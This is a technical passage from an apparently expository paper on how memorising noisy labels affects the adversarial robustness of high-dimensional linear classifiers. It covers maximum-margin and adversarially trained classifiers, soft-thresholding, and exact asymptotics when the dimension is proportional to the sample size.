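| Noise rate η | Largest a/‖μ‖ | Signal ratio ρ | Signal length ‖μ‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 5.0 | 224 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 2.3 | 151 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 129 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 112 |

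When 1% of the labels are wrong, the trained classifier withstands a radius at least 18% smaller than the ideal rule does. Such a small noise rate matters because the fraction of the radius lost is about 2√η when the noise rate η is near zero.

Because ρ also depends on n, the bound implies that collecting more data can eventually lower the alignment. With ‖μ‖ = 40, d = 1,000,000 and η = 0.1 fixed, the alignment rises from 11.6 at n = 100 to its maximum of 20 at about n = 1,040, then falls to about 15 at n = 5,000. With correct labels, it would be nearly 38 at n = 5,000. More examples improve the estimate of μ, but a tenth of them carry wrong labels that the classifier must also fit. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) reports a similar "curse of sample size" for interpolating estimators in nonparametric regression.

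### Strong signals and attacks beyond the margin

At the value of ρ where a/‖μ‖ is largest, the training margin γ equals ‖μ‖. For weaker signals, γ is larger than ‖μ‖, so adversarial training interpolates and returns the same poor direction throughout the failure window. For stronger signals, γ is smaller than ‖μ‖, and the window has two parts.

When ‖μ‖ = 1,000 and n, d and η are as in the running example, the maximum-margin classifier has an alignment of 131 and a training margin of 165. Adversarial training at ε = 150 fits all the labels under attack, but the resulting classifier misclassifies nearly every new input under attack. At ε = 200, no linear classifier can fit all the labels under attack, and the training loss has a finite minimiser.

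Minimising the attacked exponential loss in the idealised geometry gives a very different direction, with an alignment of about 664. This classifier assigns the ten mislabelled training inputs to their true class. On new data, it withstands attacks of radius 200, and also the attacks of radius 150 that defeated the classifier trained against them. Adversarial training improves robustness here because the attack is too strong for the classifier to interpolate the training data.

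In the running example, where ‖μ‖ = 40, adversarial training cannot reject wrong labels in this way. It can do so only if the signal is strong enough to make them hard to memorise.

### Vulnerable regions around memorised labels

Earlier work traces adversarial vulnerability directly to the memorised examples. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved that under certain conditions every classifier that interpolates wrong labels, linear or not, is vulnerable. They measure error against the true class and allow attacks in any p-norm.

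Suppose N balls of radius ε/2 together contain a new input with probability at least c₁. Each ball must have probability at least c₂/N, with c₂ no larger than c₁, and may contain inputs of only one true class. Each training label is flipped independently with probability η. If

n ≥ (N/(ηc₂)) log(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has a robust error of at least c₁ against attacks of radius ε.

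A given training example falls into a given ball and carries a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/N. The probability that none of the n examples does so is at most exp(−nηc₂/N), which is at most δ/N by the condition on n. By a union bound over the N balls, every ball contains a mislabelled training example with probability at least 1 − δ. An interpolating classifier predicts the wrong class at each of these examples. Any two points of a ball are at most ε apart, so the attacker can move every new input in the ball onto the mislabelled example.

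If each class fits inside a ball of radius ε/2, two balls cover all the data. At η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 74 training examples are then enough for every interpolating classifier to fail on every attacked input. The standard error can still be zero, because a classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

Sanyal and colleagues also constructed a problem in which not fitting the noise gives a robust classifier. The inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the true class depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number have an odd sum. Classifiers that use such a rule cannot fit wrong labels within an interval. With enough data, the rule with the fewest training errors classifies every input correctly, even under attacks of any radius below 1/4. Classifiers built from arbitrary intervals can fit every wrong label and still have zero standard error. But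 for any fixed attack radius, however small, every such classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust error of at least 0.1 once the sample is large enough.

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removed the two restrictive conditions on the balls. Suppose any bounded region contains a new input with probability P, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. If n is at least (8N/(Pη)) log(2N/δ), every interpolating classifier has a robust error of at least P/4, with probability at least 1 − δ. This more general result requires n to grow with the covering number N, which usually grows exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST's 784-pixel digit images and changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples.

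They also show that any general theorem must involve such numbers. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and attacks of radius below 1/4, some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy labels while its robust error goes to zero as d grows. This is possible because the training points are far apart, and the neighbourhoods of the mislabelled ones cover almost none of the sphere. The example shows that a classifier can interpolate noisy labels and stay robust, but it concerns memorisation more than learning, since almost all inputs on a high-dimensional sphere belong to the same class under their labelling rule.

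A classifier's shape can make each memorised label more harmful. In another construction by Paleka and Sanyal, all inputs lie on a line in the plane. Each memorised label creates a T-shaped region of wrong predictions that is very narrow on the line and wide just above it. Standard error stays low because few inputs fall in the narrow part, but an attacker can move many inputs slightly upwards into the wide part. About 1/η training examples are then enough to cause substantial robust error, while a classifier without the wide parts remains robust.

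All of these results require a mislabelled training example close to the new input. That almost never happens in the running example, where two inputs are typically about 1,414 units apart. The probability that a given training input lies within 20 units of a typical new input is below 10^(−1,600,000).

Moving a new input 20 units against w carries it across the boundary, although it remains about 1,400 units from every training input. The same shift works for nearly every input of a class, so the attacker needs to know only w, not where the mislabelled examples lie. Correcting every wrong label would remove the vulnerable regions that Sanyal and colleagues describe, but in the running example the attack of radius 20 would remain almost as effective.

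## Attacks that change every coordinate a little

When the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, the shift is b = ε‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2. It reaches its maximum, ε√d, when all coordinates of w have the same magnitude. A classifier that memorises labels through high-dimensional noise comes close to this maximum, so fitting noise can harm robustness most under coordinatewise attacks.

### The theorem for p above 2

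When p exceeds 2, the dual exponent q is below 2, and ‖w‖_q can be much larger than ‖w‖_2. Hölder's inequality limits the ratio to d^(1/q − 1/2), which w reaches when all its weights have the same magnitude. Chen and colleagues use this worst case for the attack on a new example. In the limit of long training, their bound on the robust risk becomes

η + exp(−C′(A − εd^(1/q − 1/2))²),

with the same lower bound A on the alignment as for smaller p. The exponent 1/q − 1/2 equals 1/2 − 1/p. At d = 1,000,000 the extra factor is therefore 32 for p = 4 and 251 for p = 10, and it approaches 1,000 as p grows.

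The bound is informative only if A exceeds εd^(1/q − 1/2). Since A is at most of order ‖μ‖²/√d, the radius ε can be at most of order ‖μ‖²/d^(1/q). If ‖μ‖ grows like d^r with r between 1/4 and 1/2, the robust risk converges to η when ε is a small enough multiple of ‖μ‖²/d^(1/q).

Chen and colleagues require a smaller radius, of order ‖μ‖/d^(1/q), which is stricter by a factor of ‖μ‖. They call their requirement slightly stronger than the one for standard risk, but the two differ by a factor of √d. In the running example, as p goes to infinity, the looser scale ‖μ‖²/d is 0.0016 per coordinate and the stricter scale is 0.00004.

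The theorem covers every finite p but not p = ∞. Its limit on the step size has a factor of d^(1 + p/2) in the denominator. This factor is 10³⁶ at p = 10 and d = 1,000,000, and at p = ∞ the permitted step is zero. Chen and colleagues nevertheless simulate attacks on every coordinate, with a radius of 0.01 and a signal spread evenly over all coordinates.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove the restriction on step sizes for the training half of the problem. They study logistic loss when the attacker can change every coordinate, and prove that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, provided the training set is robustly separable. The earlier proof by Li and colleagues needed step sizes exponentially small in √d.

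This does not extend Chen and colleagues' risk bound to p = ∞, because their proof also needs the loss to fall at every step. Feng and Paudice show that this can fail with a constant step size. For any attack radius and number of steps, they construct a training set on which the loss is still a fixed distance above its minimum after that many steps and goes up infinitely often. They do not prove any results about test risk.

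### A missing power of d in the proof

In their lemma on the ratio of losses, Chen and colleagues drop a factor of d when they add up the attack's effect over all n examples. The sharper inequality that repairs this step for p at most 2 is weaker for larger p, where it gives

|v·z_i| ≤ ‖z_i‖_q ≤ √c₀ · d^(1/q),

where v is again the attacker's best move of size 1. The accumulated attack term is then of order nεd^(1/q), and it stays below d only if ε is at most of order d^(1/p)/n.

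The robust bound still holds. It is informative only when ε is below a multiple of ‖μ‖²/d^(1/q), and the theorem requires ‖μ‖² to be at most d/(Cn), so ε is then below a small multiple of d^(1/p)/n.

The bound on standard risk is less secure because the theorem claims it for radii up to a constant. If n is fixed, d^(1/p)/n eventually exceeds any constant as d grows. But if n grows almost as fast as √d, d^(1/p)/n goes to zero for every p above 2, and the repaired argument no longer covers all radii up to a constant.

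### What memorised noise costs

In the running example, the maximum-margin classifier is mostly a weighted sum of a hundred Gaussian noise vectors. Its million weights are therefore themselves close to Gaussian, and for such weights

‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 ≈ √(2d/π) ≈ 798.

This is 80% of the largest possible value, so Hölder's inequality is nearly tight. The alignment is 11.6, so an attack of about 11.6/798 = 0.0145 per coordinate cancels it. The training points have a margin of 105, so they withstand changes of up to 0.13 per coordinate, nine times as much.

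How bad a radius of 0.0145 is depends on how the signal is distributed across coordinates. If μ is spread evenly, each of its coordinates equals 0.04, and an attacker who can change every coordinate by that much can erase the signal. The ideal rule then has D = 40 − 1,000ε, so it withstands attacks of almost 0.04. The trained classifier reaches 36% of that radius, compared with 29% of the ideal rule's radius against Euclidean attacks. Spreading weight over all coordinates puts the trained classifier at little disadvantage here, because the ideal rule has to do it too.

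When the whole signal is on one coordinate, the ideal rule uses only that coordinate and withstands a change of almost 40 in every coordinate. The trained classifier withstands only 0.015, about 2,600 times less. Its unit weight vector has a weight of 0.29 on the signal coordinate, while its absolute weights add up to about 764. Nearly all of its vulnerability therefore comes from coordinates that carry no information about the class, though these same coordinates make the overfitting benign when there is no attacker.

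For weak signals, the radius withstood is roughly

(1 − 2η)√(π/2) · √n · ‖μ‖²/d.

The theorem's scale of ‖μ‖²/d is smaller by a factor of order √n because its lower bound on the alignment is too low by that factor. Its dependence on d is right, which matters for simulations with a fixed radius. With 50 examples, ‖μ‖ = d^0.3 and an evenly spread signal, as in one of Chen and colleagues' settings, the formula falls to 0.01 at about ten million dimensions. The simulations stop at 2,500 dimensions, where the robust risk is still falling towards η. At ten billion dimensions, each coordinate of μ would be only 0.01, and no classifier could do better than guessing under an attack of that size.

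### Adversarial training as soft-thresholding

These figures are for the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. Training against coordinatewise attacks leads to a different one, and the optimality conditions of the robust problem show how it differs. The solution combines the vectors z_i − εv, with coefficients α_i that are positive only for examples with the lowest score under attack:

w = Σ α_i(z_i − εv),

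where v_j is the sign of w_j, or some number between −1 and 1 if w_j is zero. Let Λ be the sum of the coefficients, and let z̄ = Σ α_i z_i/Λ be the corresponding weighted average of the labelled inputs. Dividing by Λ gives w_j/Λ = z̄_j − εv_j for each coordinate.

If w_j is positive, then z̄_j must exceed ε, and w_j/Λ is z̄_j − ε. If w_j is negative, z̄_j must lie below −ε, and w_j/Λ is z̄_j + ε. If w_j is zero, z̄_j lies between −ε and ε. All three cases fit one formula:

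w_j = Λ · sign(z̄_j) · max(|z̄_j| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. It moves every coordinate of the average towards zero by ε and sets those smaller than ε in magnitude to zero. For the single training point (2, 1), it gives the direction (1.5, 0.5) at ε = 0.5 and (1, 0) at ε = 1, as before. The ideal rule soft-thresholds μ, and the estimator of Dan and colleagues soft-thresholds an estimated mean. Adversarial training differs because the weights in its average depend on how hard each example is to fit.

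Gradient descent reaches the exact zeros only in the limit. Feng and Paudice prove that after t steps, the distance between the unit vector along w and its limit is at most a constant multiple of (ln ln t)/(ln t). They show that this rate is tight for two training points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), with a radius of 1/4. In this example, thresholding makes the second weight zero in the limit, but the leading term of the distance is still 0.19 after a million steps.

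### Small thresholds and evenly spread signals

Each coordinate of z̄ averages n noise terms, so its standard deviation is about 1/√n, or 0.1 in the running example. A threshold ε far below that barely changes the direction of z̄, because it sets only a fraction of about 0.8ε√n of the coordinates to zero and shrinks the rest by only ε.

For the evenly spread signal, a heuristic calculation estimates that adversarial training raises the radius withstood from 0.0145 to about 0.0154. The calculation treats the weights in the average as fixed when working out which coordinates survive, then chooses those weights so that all training examples have equal scores. At the larger radius, adversarial training removes about 12% of the weights in w and turns w by about five degrees.

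A larger threshold cannot help in this regime if the signal is evenly spread. The attacker erases such a signal at ε = ‖μ‖/√d, which is smaller than 1/√n whenever the signal ratio ρ is below 1, and the theorem of Chen and colleagues requires ρ to be small. A threshold large enough to remove most of the noise therefore also removes all of the signal.

### Larger thresholds and sparse signals

A signal on one coordinate survives much larger thresholds. In the plain average of the running example, that coordinate is about 32, while the noise coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 would keep about 0.3% of the noise coordinates and almost all of the signal.

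When some labels are wrong, however, the examples no longer have equal weights in the average. Let w be the thresholded average, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1, and let N be the number of coordinates that survive the threshold. An example's own noise then adds about N times the example's weight to its score. The signal adds μ·w to the score if the label is right and subtracts μ·w if it is wrong. For all scores to be equal, a mislabelled example must have about 2(μ·w)/N more weight than a correctly labelled one. As the threshold rises, N falls, and the ten mislabelled examples make up a growing share of the average. Since they point away from μ, they cancel part of the signal.

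The table shows the same heuristic calculation for a signal that lies entirely on one coordinate. The radius withstood is the radius at which the attack cancels the alignment on new data.

| Radius used in training | Weight of a wrong example relative to a right one | Radius withstood with ten wrong labels | Radius withstood with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
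| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.32 | 14 |

All of these classifiers fit all hundred training labels under the attack used in training and have a standard risk very close to 0.1. But with ten wrong labels, the classifiers trained at 0.05 and 0.1 fail against their training attacks on new data. The classifier trained at 0.3 barely withstands its training attack, with a robust risk of about 0.15. Its robust risk against an attack of 0.2 is very close to 0.1.

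Adversarial training can help a great deal against coordinatewise attacks, even while it fits wrong labels, but in this example the training radius must be larger than the attack radius. Against Euclidean attacks, changing the training radius had no effect as long as it stayed below the margin.

Wrong labels also reduce robustness far more here than in the Euclidean case. With training at radius 0.3, correcting all of them would raise the attack radius the classifier withstands from 0.32 to about 14, whereas in the Euclidean case it rose only from 11.6 to 14.9. With correct labels, every example has about the same weight, so thresholding can remove the noise without weakening the signal.

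### What remains unproved

The optimality conditions are exact, but the figures in the table have not been proved, because the weights depend on the training data. If the weights were fixed in advance, the noise coordinates of the average would be independent Gaussians, and standard results would give the number that survive the threshold. With correct labels, symmetry suggests that the weights are nearly equal. With flipped labels they can differ by a factor of five, and a proof would have to control the surviving coordinates for all the weightings that training might produce.

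The loss-ratio lemma does not fill this gap, because it applies only at radii where the robust classifier is still close to the ordinary one. In the limit of large p, its repaired form requires a radius of at most order 1/n, which is 0.01 in the running example, while thresholding starts to matter around 1/√n, or 0.1. Showing that a sparse signal allows robust benign overfitting at larger radii would require both an upper bound on ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 and a lower bound on the alignment.

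### Matching the regularisation to the attack

Gradient descent favours a small ‖w‖_2, but one can choose an optimiser or a penalty that favours a small ‖w‖_1 from the start.

The error bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. Let w* be the weights of the linear rule that they assume labels every input correctly even under attack. For n examples and a coordinatewise attack, the part of the bound due to the attack is ε‖w*‖_1/(2√n) if the classifier's 1-norm is limited, and ε‖w*‖_2√d/(2√n) if its Euclidean norm is limited. If w* has k nonzero entries of similar size, the first expression is proportional to k and the second to √(kd), so the second is larger by a factor of about √(d/k). When w* has one nonzero entry out of a million, that factor is 1,000.

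The Euclidean norm can be the better choice. If w* uses all coordinates and each input has only k nonzero entries, the attack terms are about equal, but the rest of the bound is of order √(kd) for the Euclidean norm and d√(log d) for the 1-norm. When w* and the inputs both use all coordinates, the bounds predict similar results under strong attacks. In the simulations, however, when there were few training examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent than for gradient descent.

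The advantage of a matched optimiser also depends on the radius. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the robust maximum-margin classifiers for all norms coincide at the largest radius that keeps the training set robustly separable. Near that radius, gradient descent therefore ends up close to the classifier that coordinate descent would find. This fits the heuristic table, where a larger training radius makes the weights sparser.

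Changing how the model represents its weights can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. If each weight is the difference of two squares, w_j = u_j² − v_j², and gradient descent adjusts u and v, a small Euclidean norm of u and v corresponds to a small 1-norm of w. Tsilivis and colleagues show that if the training loss goes to zero, adversarial training of this "diagonal network" leads to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of the 1-norm problem, though they did not prove that this point is the global minimum. In their simulations, the diagonal network generalised much better than a model trained by gradient descent on w.

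For nonlinear networks, it is harder to predict which optimizer best matches the attack. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on images of the digits 2 and 7, using either gradient descent or sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. At an attack radius of 0.2, both methods fitted all the training images under attack, but sign descent's robust test accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

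*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty proportional to Σ|w_j|^r to the adversarial training loss, so the geometry can be varied continuously by changing r. The paper computes the resulting test errors exactly for large n and d at a fixed ratio. The inputs come from a single Gaussian cloud, and a random linear rule assigns the labels. In the paper's equations, each weight is the solution to a one-dimensional problem that combines the penalty with a term from the attack. When the attacker can change every coordinate, that term is proportional to |w_j|, so soft-thresholding appears here too.

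With the strength of each penalty tuned for the best result, r = 1 beats r = 2 when the attack is strong and training examples are few. It does better because it has a lower boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without the attack but wrong under it. As n/d goes to zero, the boundary error also goes to zero for r = 1, but not for r = 2 or r = 3. With as many examples as dimensions, the best r decreases smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack gets stronger.

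Neither of these studies settles what happens when a classifier has to fit wrong labels. In the simulations of Tsilivis and colleagues, mismatched norms reduced robustness even though every label was correct. By contrast, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* attributes the vulnerability of minimum-norm regression to the fitted noise. The model of Vilucchio and colleagues can include noisy labels, but a classifier with a tuned penalty need not fit them.

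Favouring a small 1-norm may also make interpolation less benign. Chen and colleagues cite a negative result by Chatterji and Long for basis pursuit, the regression method that fits every training value with the smallest possible sum of absolute weights. Small changes to every coordinate affect a sparse classifier less, but it also has fewer coordinates over which to spread the effect of fitting wrong labels.

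## When the dimension is proportional to the sample size

The theorems on benign overfitting require d to be much larger than n. If n and d instead grow with n/d fixed, any two noise vectors are still almost at right angles, but there are enough of them that their small overlaps add up. At n/d = 0.5, the matrix of their inner products, divided by d, has eigenvalues from about 0.09 to 2.9, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 in the running example. Fitting one label through its own noise therefore changes the other scores by amounts that do not vanish as n and d grow.

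The test errors converge to limits that we can compute exactly, with no unknown constants. If ‖μ‖ is also fixed, these limits are generally above the lowest possible risk, so the harm from overfitting doesn't vanish as the sample size grows.

### The robust separability threshold

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi study two Gaussian clouds in this limit. The signal length ‖μ‖ tends to a constant, and the attack radius is a fixed multiple of the p-norm of μ. Every label is correct, so the only hard examples to fit are those whose noise moves them towards or across the best boundary.

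They prove that robust separability has a sharp threshold in n/d. Below it, some linear classifier fits the whole sample under attack with probability tending to 1, and above it this probability tends to 0. Let c be the cosine of the angle between w and μ, let g be a standard normal variable, and let (x)₊ mean x if x is positive and zero otherwise. For Euclidean attacks, the threshold is

max over c of (1 − c²) / E[(ε − c‖μ‖ + g)₊²].

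Their general theorem has a minimum here, but their worked examples use a maximum. The maximum is correct because a sample is separable if at least one direction separates it.

With ‖μ‖ = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 3.70 without an attack, 1.51 at ε = 0.5, 0.72 at ε = 1 and 0.24 at ε = 2. At ε = 1, no classifier does better than guessing on attacked new inputs, but if n is below 0.72d, some classifier fits every training example under that attack.

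For other norms, the threshold also depends on how the signal is spread over the coordinates. The numerator then involves the spherical width of a set of weight vectors, the average distance the set extends in a random direction. The dual norm of these vectors is limited to 1/ε, so a stronger attacker (larger ε) shrinks the set and lowers the threshold.

### The Gaussian comparison method

Such formulas are difficult to derive because w depends on all n × d noise entries. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which extends an inequality by Gordon, replaces the noise matrix with two independent Gaussian vectors, one with n entries and one with d. The simpler problem has the same limiting optimum, and its solution depends on only a few numbers, such as the length of w and its component along μ.

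For the maximum-margin classifier, the method gives a simple limit on how far training can raise the examples' scores. Consider a unit vector w with cosine c to μ. If w were independent of the training data, example i would have a score of c‖μ‖ + g_i, where g_i is standard normal and comes from the vector of length n. To give every example a score of at least m, training must make up the shortfalls (m − c‖μ‖ − g_i)₊. The vector of length d limits the sum of the squared corrections to d(1 − c²).

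Dividing the budget by d gives the condition

c² + (n/d) E[(m − c‖μ‖ + g)₊²] ≤ 1.

The training margin γ is the largest m for which some c satisfies this condition. The corresponding c gives the alignment a = c‖μ‖. Setting m = ε and solving for n/d gives the separability threshold.

When d is much larger than n, the margin is so large that nearly every example has a shortfall, and the positive part makes no difference. The condition then becomes c² + (n/d)[(m − a)² + 1] ≤ 1. This is the condition from the idealised geometry of orthogonal noise, apart from an extra n/d, which is 0.0001 in the running example. The exact theory therefore supports the earlier approximation.

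Above the threshold, the weights stay finite and the loss function matters. Let θ be the component of w along μ, α the length of the rest, and r = √(α² + θ²). For Euclidean attacks, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi obtain θ and α from the saddle point of

E[e(rg + θ‖μ‖ − εr; α/(β√(n/d)))] − αβ/(2√(n/d)),

minimised over θ and α and maximised over β. Here e(x; κ) is the smallest value of (x − t)²/(2κ) + ℓ(t) over all t, where ℓ is the training loss.

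The first argument of e is the score of a new example after the attack. A training example has a different score because it has influenced the weights. The minimisation over t accounts for this by moving the score towards a lower loss, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved. The alignment is θ‖μ‖/r. For general norms, the equations must also include the dual norm of w, and they have seven unknowns below the threshold and six above it.

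### Reading one curve

When ‖μ‖ = 1 and n = d, the sample is robustly separable at every Euclidean training radius from zero to 0.77, and the limiting classifier has an alignment of 0.53 throughout this range. Its standard accuracy therefore stays at 0.70, while a classifier built from the true μ would reach 0.84. If the attack at test time has the same radius as in training, robust accuracy falls from 0.70 at radius zero to 0.41 at radius 0.77, where the best possible value is 0.59.

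Beyond a radius of 0.77, training can no longer fit every attacked example, and standard accuracy rises. It approaches 0.76 as the radius approaches 1.41, where training returns w = 0. Just before that point, all weights are tiny and all examples have nearly the same loss gradient. The classifier is therefore close to the plain average of the labelled inputs, which has an alignment of 0.71. Robust accuracy still falls because the test attack grows with the training attack.

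In simulations with 400 dimensions, averaged over 100 trials, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that their equations matched gradient descent almost perfectly. They also found that standard accuracy always improved with more examples per dimension. This rules out double descent, in which the error rises near the separability threshold and then falls again, in their setting.

### Adding wrong labels at a fixed ratio

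The same comparison argument covers independent label flips, which Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi do not consider. For a mislabelled example, the signal counts against the recorded label, so the condition becomes

c² + (n/d){(1 − η)E[(m − a + g)₊²] + ηE[(m + a + g)₊²]} ≤ 1.

The table gives the solutions for ‖μ‖ = 4 and η = 0.1, where the lowest possible standard risk is 0.100. The last two columns describe Euclidean adversarial training just before it returns w = 0, when w has the same direction as the average.

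| n/d | Largest radius at which training interpolates | Alignment when interpolating | Standard risk when interpolating | Alignment of the average | Standard risk of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 1.90 | 0.12 | 2.84 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.16 | 3.66 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.20 | 3.82 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 3.91 | 0.100 |

As n/d rises from 0.1 to 2, the average gets better, while the interpolating classifier gets worse because it has fewer spare dimensions for each wrong label. If all the labels were correct, its alignment at n/d = 0.5 would be 3.41 instead of 1.43.

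A stronger signal cannot remove this effect. At n/d = 0.5, the alignment of the maximum-margin classifier levels off at about 1.87 as ‖μ‖ grows, so its standard risk stays near 0.125. The idealised formula gives a limit of 1.89, which is surprisingly close given that it assumes orthogonal noise.

Setting m = 0 in the condition limits the alignment of every interpolating classifier, however it was trained. At n/d = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the alignment can be at most about 4.4, so the standard risk must exceed η by at least about 0.000005. Benign overfitting in the strict sense is therefore impossible at a fixed ratio and noise rate. This bound would allow a very small excess risk, but the maximum-margin classifier has a much larger one.

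### Where the best robust error lies

A Euclidean attack subtracts the same amount from every classifier's alignment, so the training radius that gives the highest alignment is best against every Euclidean test radius, including zero. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) reach the same conclusion in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, using exact formulas that also include a ridge penalty.

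All training radii in the separable range give the same alignment, so only training beyond the threshold can improve the classifier. At n/d = 0.5 in the table, the interpolating classifier has a robust risk of 0.75 under an attack of radius 2. Training close to the largest useful radius, 3.50, would lower this to 0.14, compared with 0.12 for a classifier that knew μ, but the resulting classifier would not fit most of the wrong labels.

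Matching the training radius to the expected attack is therefore not the best choice here. Adversarial training is also unnecessary, because averaging the labelled inputs gives nearly the same direction. In a comparison with correct labels, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that the average had higher robust accuracy against Euclidean attacks than the adversarially trained classifier, though usually only slightly.

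Other attacks change that ranking. When the attacker can alter every coordinate, adversarial training beats the average once the radius is large enough. When the attacker's total change is limited to an amount proportional to the 1-norm of μ, the average fails completely as d grows, because its largest weight exceeds a typical one by a factor of order √(log d). Adversarial training limits the largest weight and keeps some robust accuracy.

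For coordinatewise attacks, Taheri and colleagues computed the robust error for Gaussian clouds with ‖μ‖ = 1 and compared it with simulations in 200 dimensions. They used a ridge penalty of 0.0001 and hinge loss, which is zero once a score exceeds 1 and grows linearly as the score falls below 1. The best training radius was typically larger than the test radius, and it grew as n/d fell. Training against attacks made no difference to standard accuracy when n/d was very small, raised it at intermediate values, and lowered it when n/d was very large.

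Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi likewise found that, for standard accuracy, the best coordinatewise training radius is large enough to make the sample non-separable. In these models, interpolation does not give the lowest error. But the signals are spread over all coordinates, so the results give little information about a signal on a single coordinate, where training at a larger radius can help even while the classifier interpolates.

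The formulas of Taheri and colleagues also cover a second model, in which inputs come from a single Gaussian and the label is a possibly random function of a linear score. Unlike their mixture model, this one allows noisy labels. The fixed ratio of d to n, together with a signal of fixed length, prevents benign overfitting in their setting. They remark that their results do not fully show benign overfitting and attribute this to the use of linear models, but linear classifiers do overfit benignly when d grows fast enough relative to n.

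### Noise near the boundary and different kinds of features

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses a different kind of label noise. The inputs also come from a single Gaussian distribution, but each label is the sign of a fixed linear score plus Gaussian noise. Wrong labels are therefore concentrated near the boundary. Noise with a standard deviation about a third of the score's makes 10% of the labels wrong. Independent flips are harder to fit because they also mislabel inputs far from the boundary.

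A system of eight equations gives the limiting standard error and boundary error, which add up to the robust error. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions agree well with these limits. If n/d then goes to infinity, the robust error approaches a value that is zero only when there is no label noise and no attack.

Even a perfect classifier has a boundary error in this model, because a single cloud always has inputs near the boundary. If the score has standard deviation 1 and the attacker can shift it by 0.1, the attacker can push about 8% of inputs across the boundary. A mixture of two clouds with distant centres has almost no inputs near the boundary, so its robust risk can approach the noise rate.

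Tanner and colleagues prove that when there is only one type of feature, adversarial training makes little difference once n is much larger than d. At any fixed training radius, its standard and robust errors differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times d/n. This is consistent with the Euclidean mixture with correct labels, where more data also helps every method find μ.

The choice of training attack still matters when features differ in strength. Tanner and colleagues divide the coordinates into blocks with different variances and let training protect some blocks more than others. In a model with two blocks, they prove that moving protection from the robust features to the non-robust ones can lower the boundary error while raising the standard error. If the test attack is weak enough, the total robust error falls.

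When the attack mostly acts in directions unrelated to the label, a large enough training radius removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy. When the attack acts along the direction that determines the label, there is a trade-off between boundary error and accuracy, and one intermediate training radius is best.

### Alterations that leave the true class unchanged

An attack on an input near the true rule's boundary may push it across. Robust risk counts this as a failure even when the classifier correctly follows the rule. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, therefore define a consistent attack as one that changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true rule's score unchanged.

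If w* is the weight vector of the true rule, a consistent perturbation must be at right angles to w*, so it can affect the score only through the part of w that is also at right angles to w*. For Euclidean attacks, its largest effect on the rescaled score is ε√(1 − c²), where c is now the cosine between w and w*. If w points in exactly the same direction as w*, no consistent perturbation can change the score, however large ε is.

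This definition is deliberately strict, because an alteration can change the true score without changing the true class. The error under consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error under all class-preserving attacks, and ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

The idea also applies to the two-cloud mixture, where the probability of each class given x depends only on μ·x, so alterations at right angles to μ leave it unchanged. In the running example, the classifier's cosine with μ is c = 0.29, and the factor √(1 − c²) is 0.96. Restricting the attacker to consistent alterations therefore raises the radius the classifier withstands only from 11.6 to 12.1. This means its failure is a real error about the class, not a side effect of counting alterations that change the class. Even an unrestricted attack of radius 20 moves an input by only 5.8 along μ, while the class centre is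 40 from the ideal boundary.

Restricting attacks to consistent ones matters much more for a classifier with a good direction. At n/d = 0.5 in the table, the average withstands ordinary attacks of size up to 3.66 and consistent attacks up to about 9.1, while the interpolating classifier withstands ordinary attacks up to 1.43 and consistent attacks up to 1.53. Ordinary robust risk therefore understates the average's advantage, because much of the attack that makes the average err runs along μ and would also make the ideal rule err.

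More data reduces this vulnerability but does not remove it at a finite n/d. In the model of Vilucchio and colleagues, when the true weights w* come from a continuous distribution, even the best possible estimate has a cosine below 1 with w*, so it always has a component at right angles to w* that an attacker can use. However, for certain discrete or sparse weights, exact recovery is possible above a critical sample size. In their calculations for trained classifiers, the error under consistent attacks falls faster than ordinary robust error as n/d grows.

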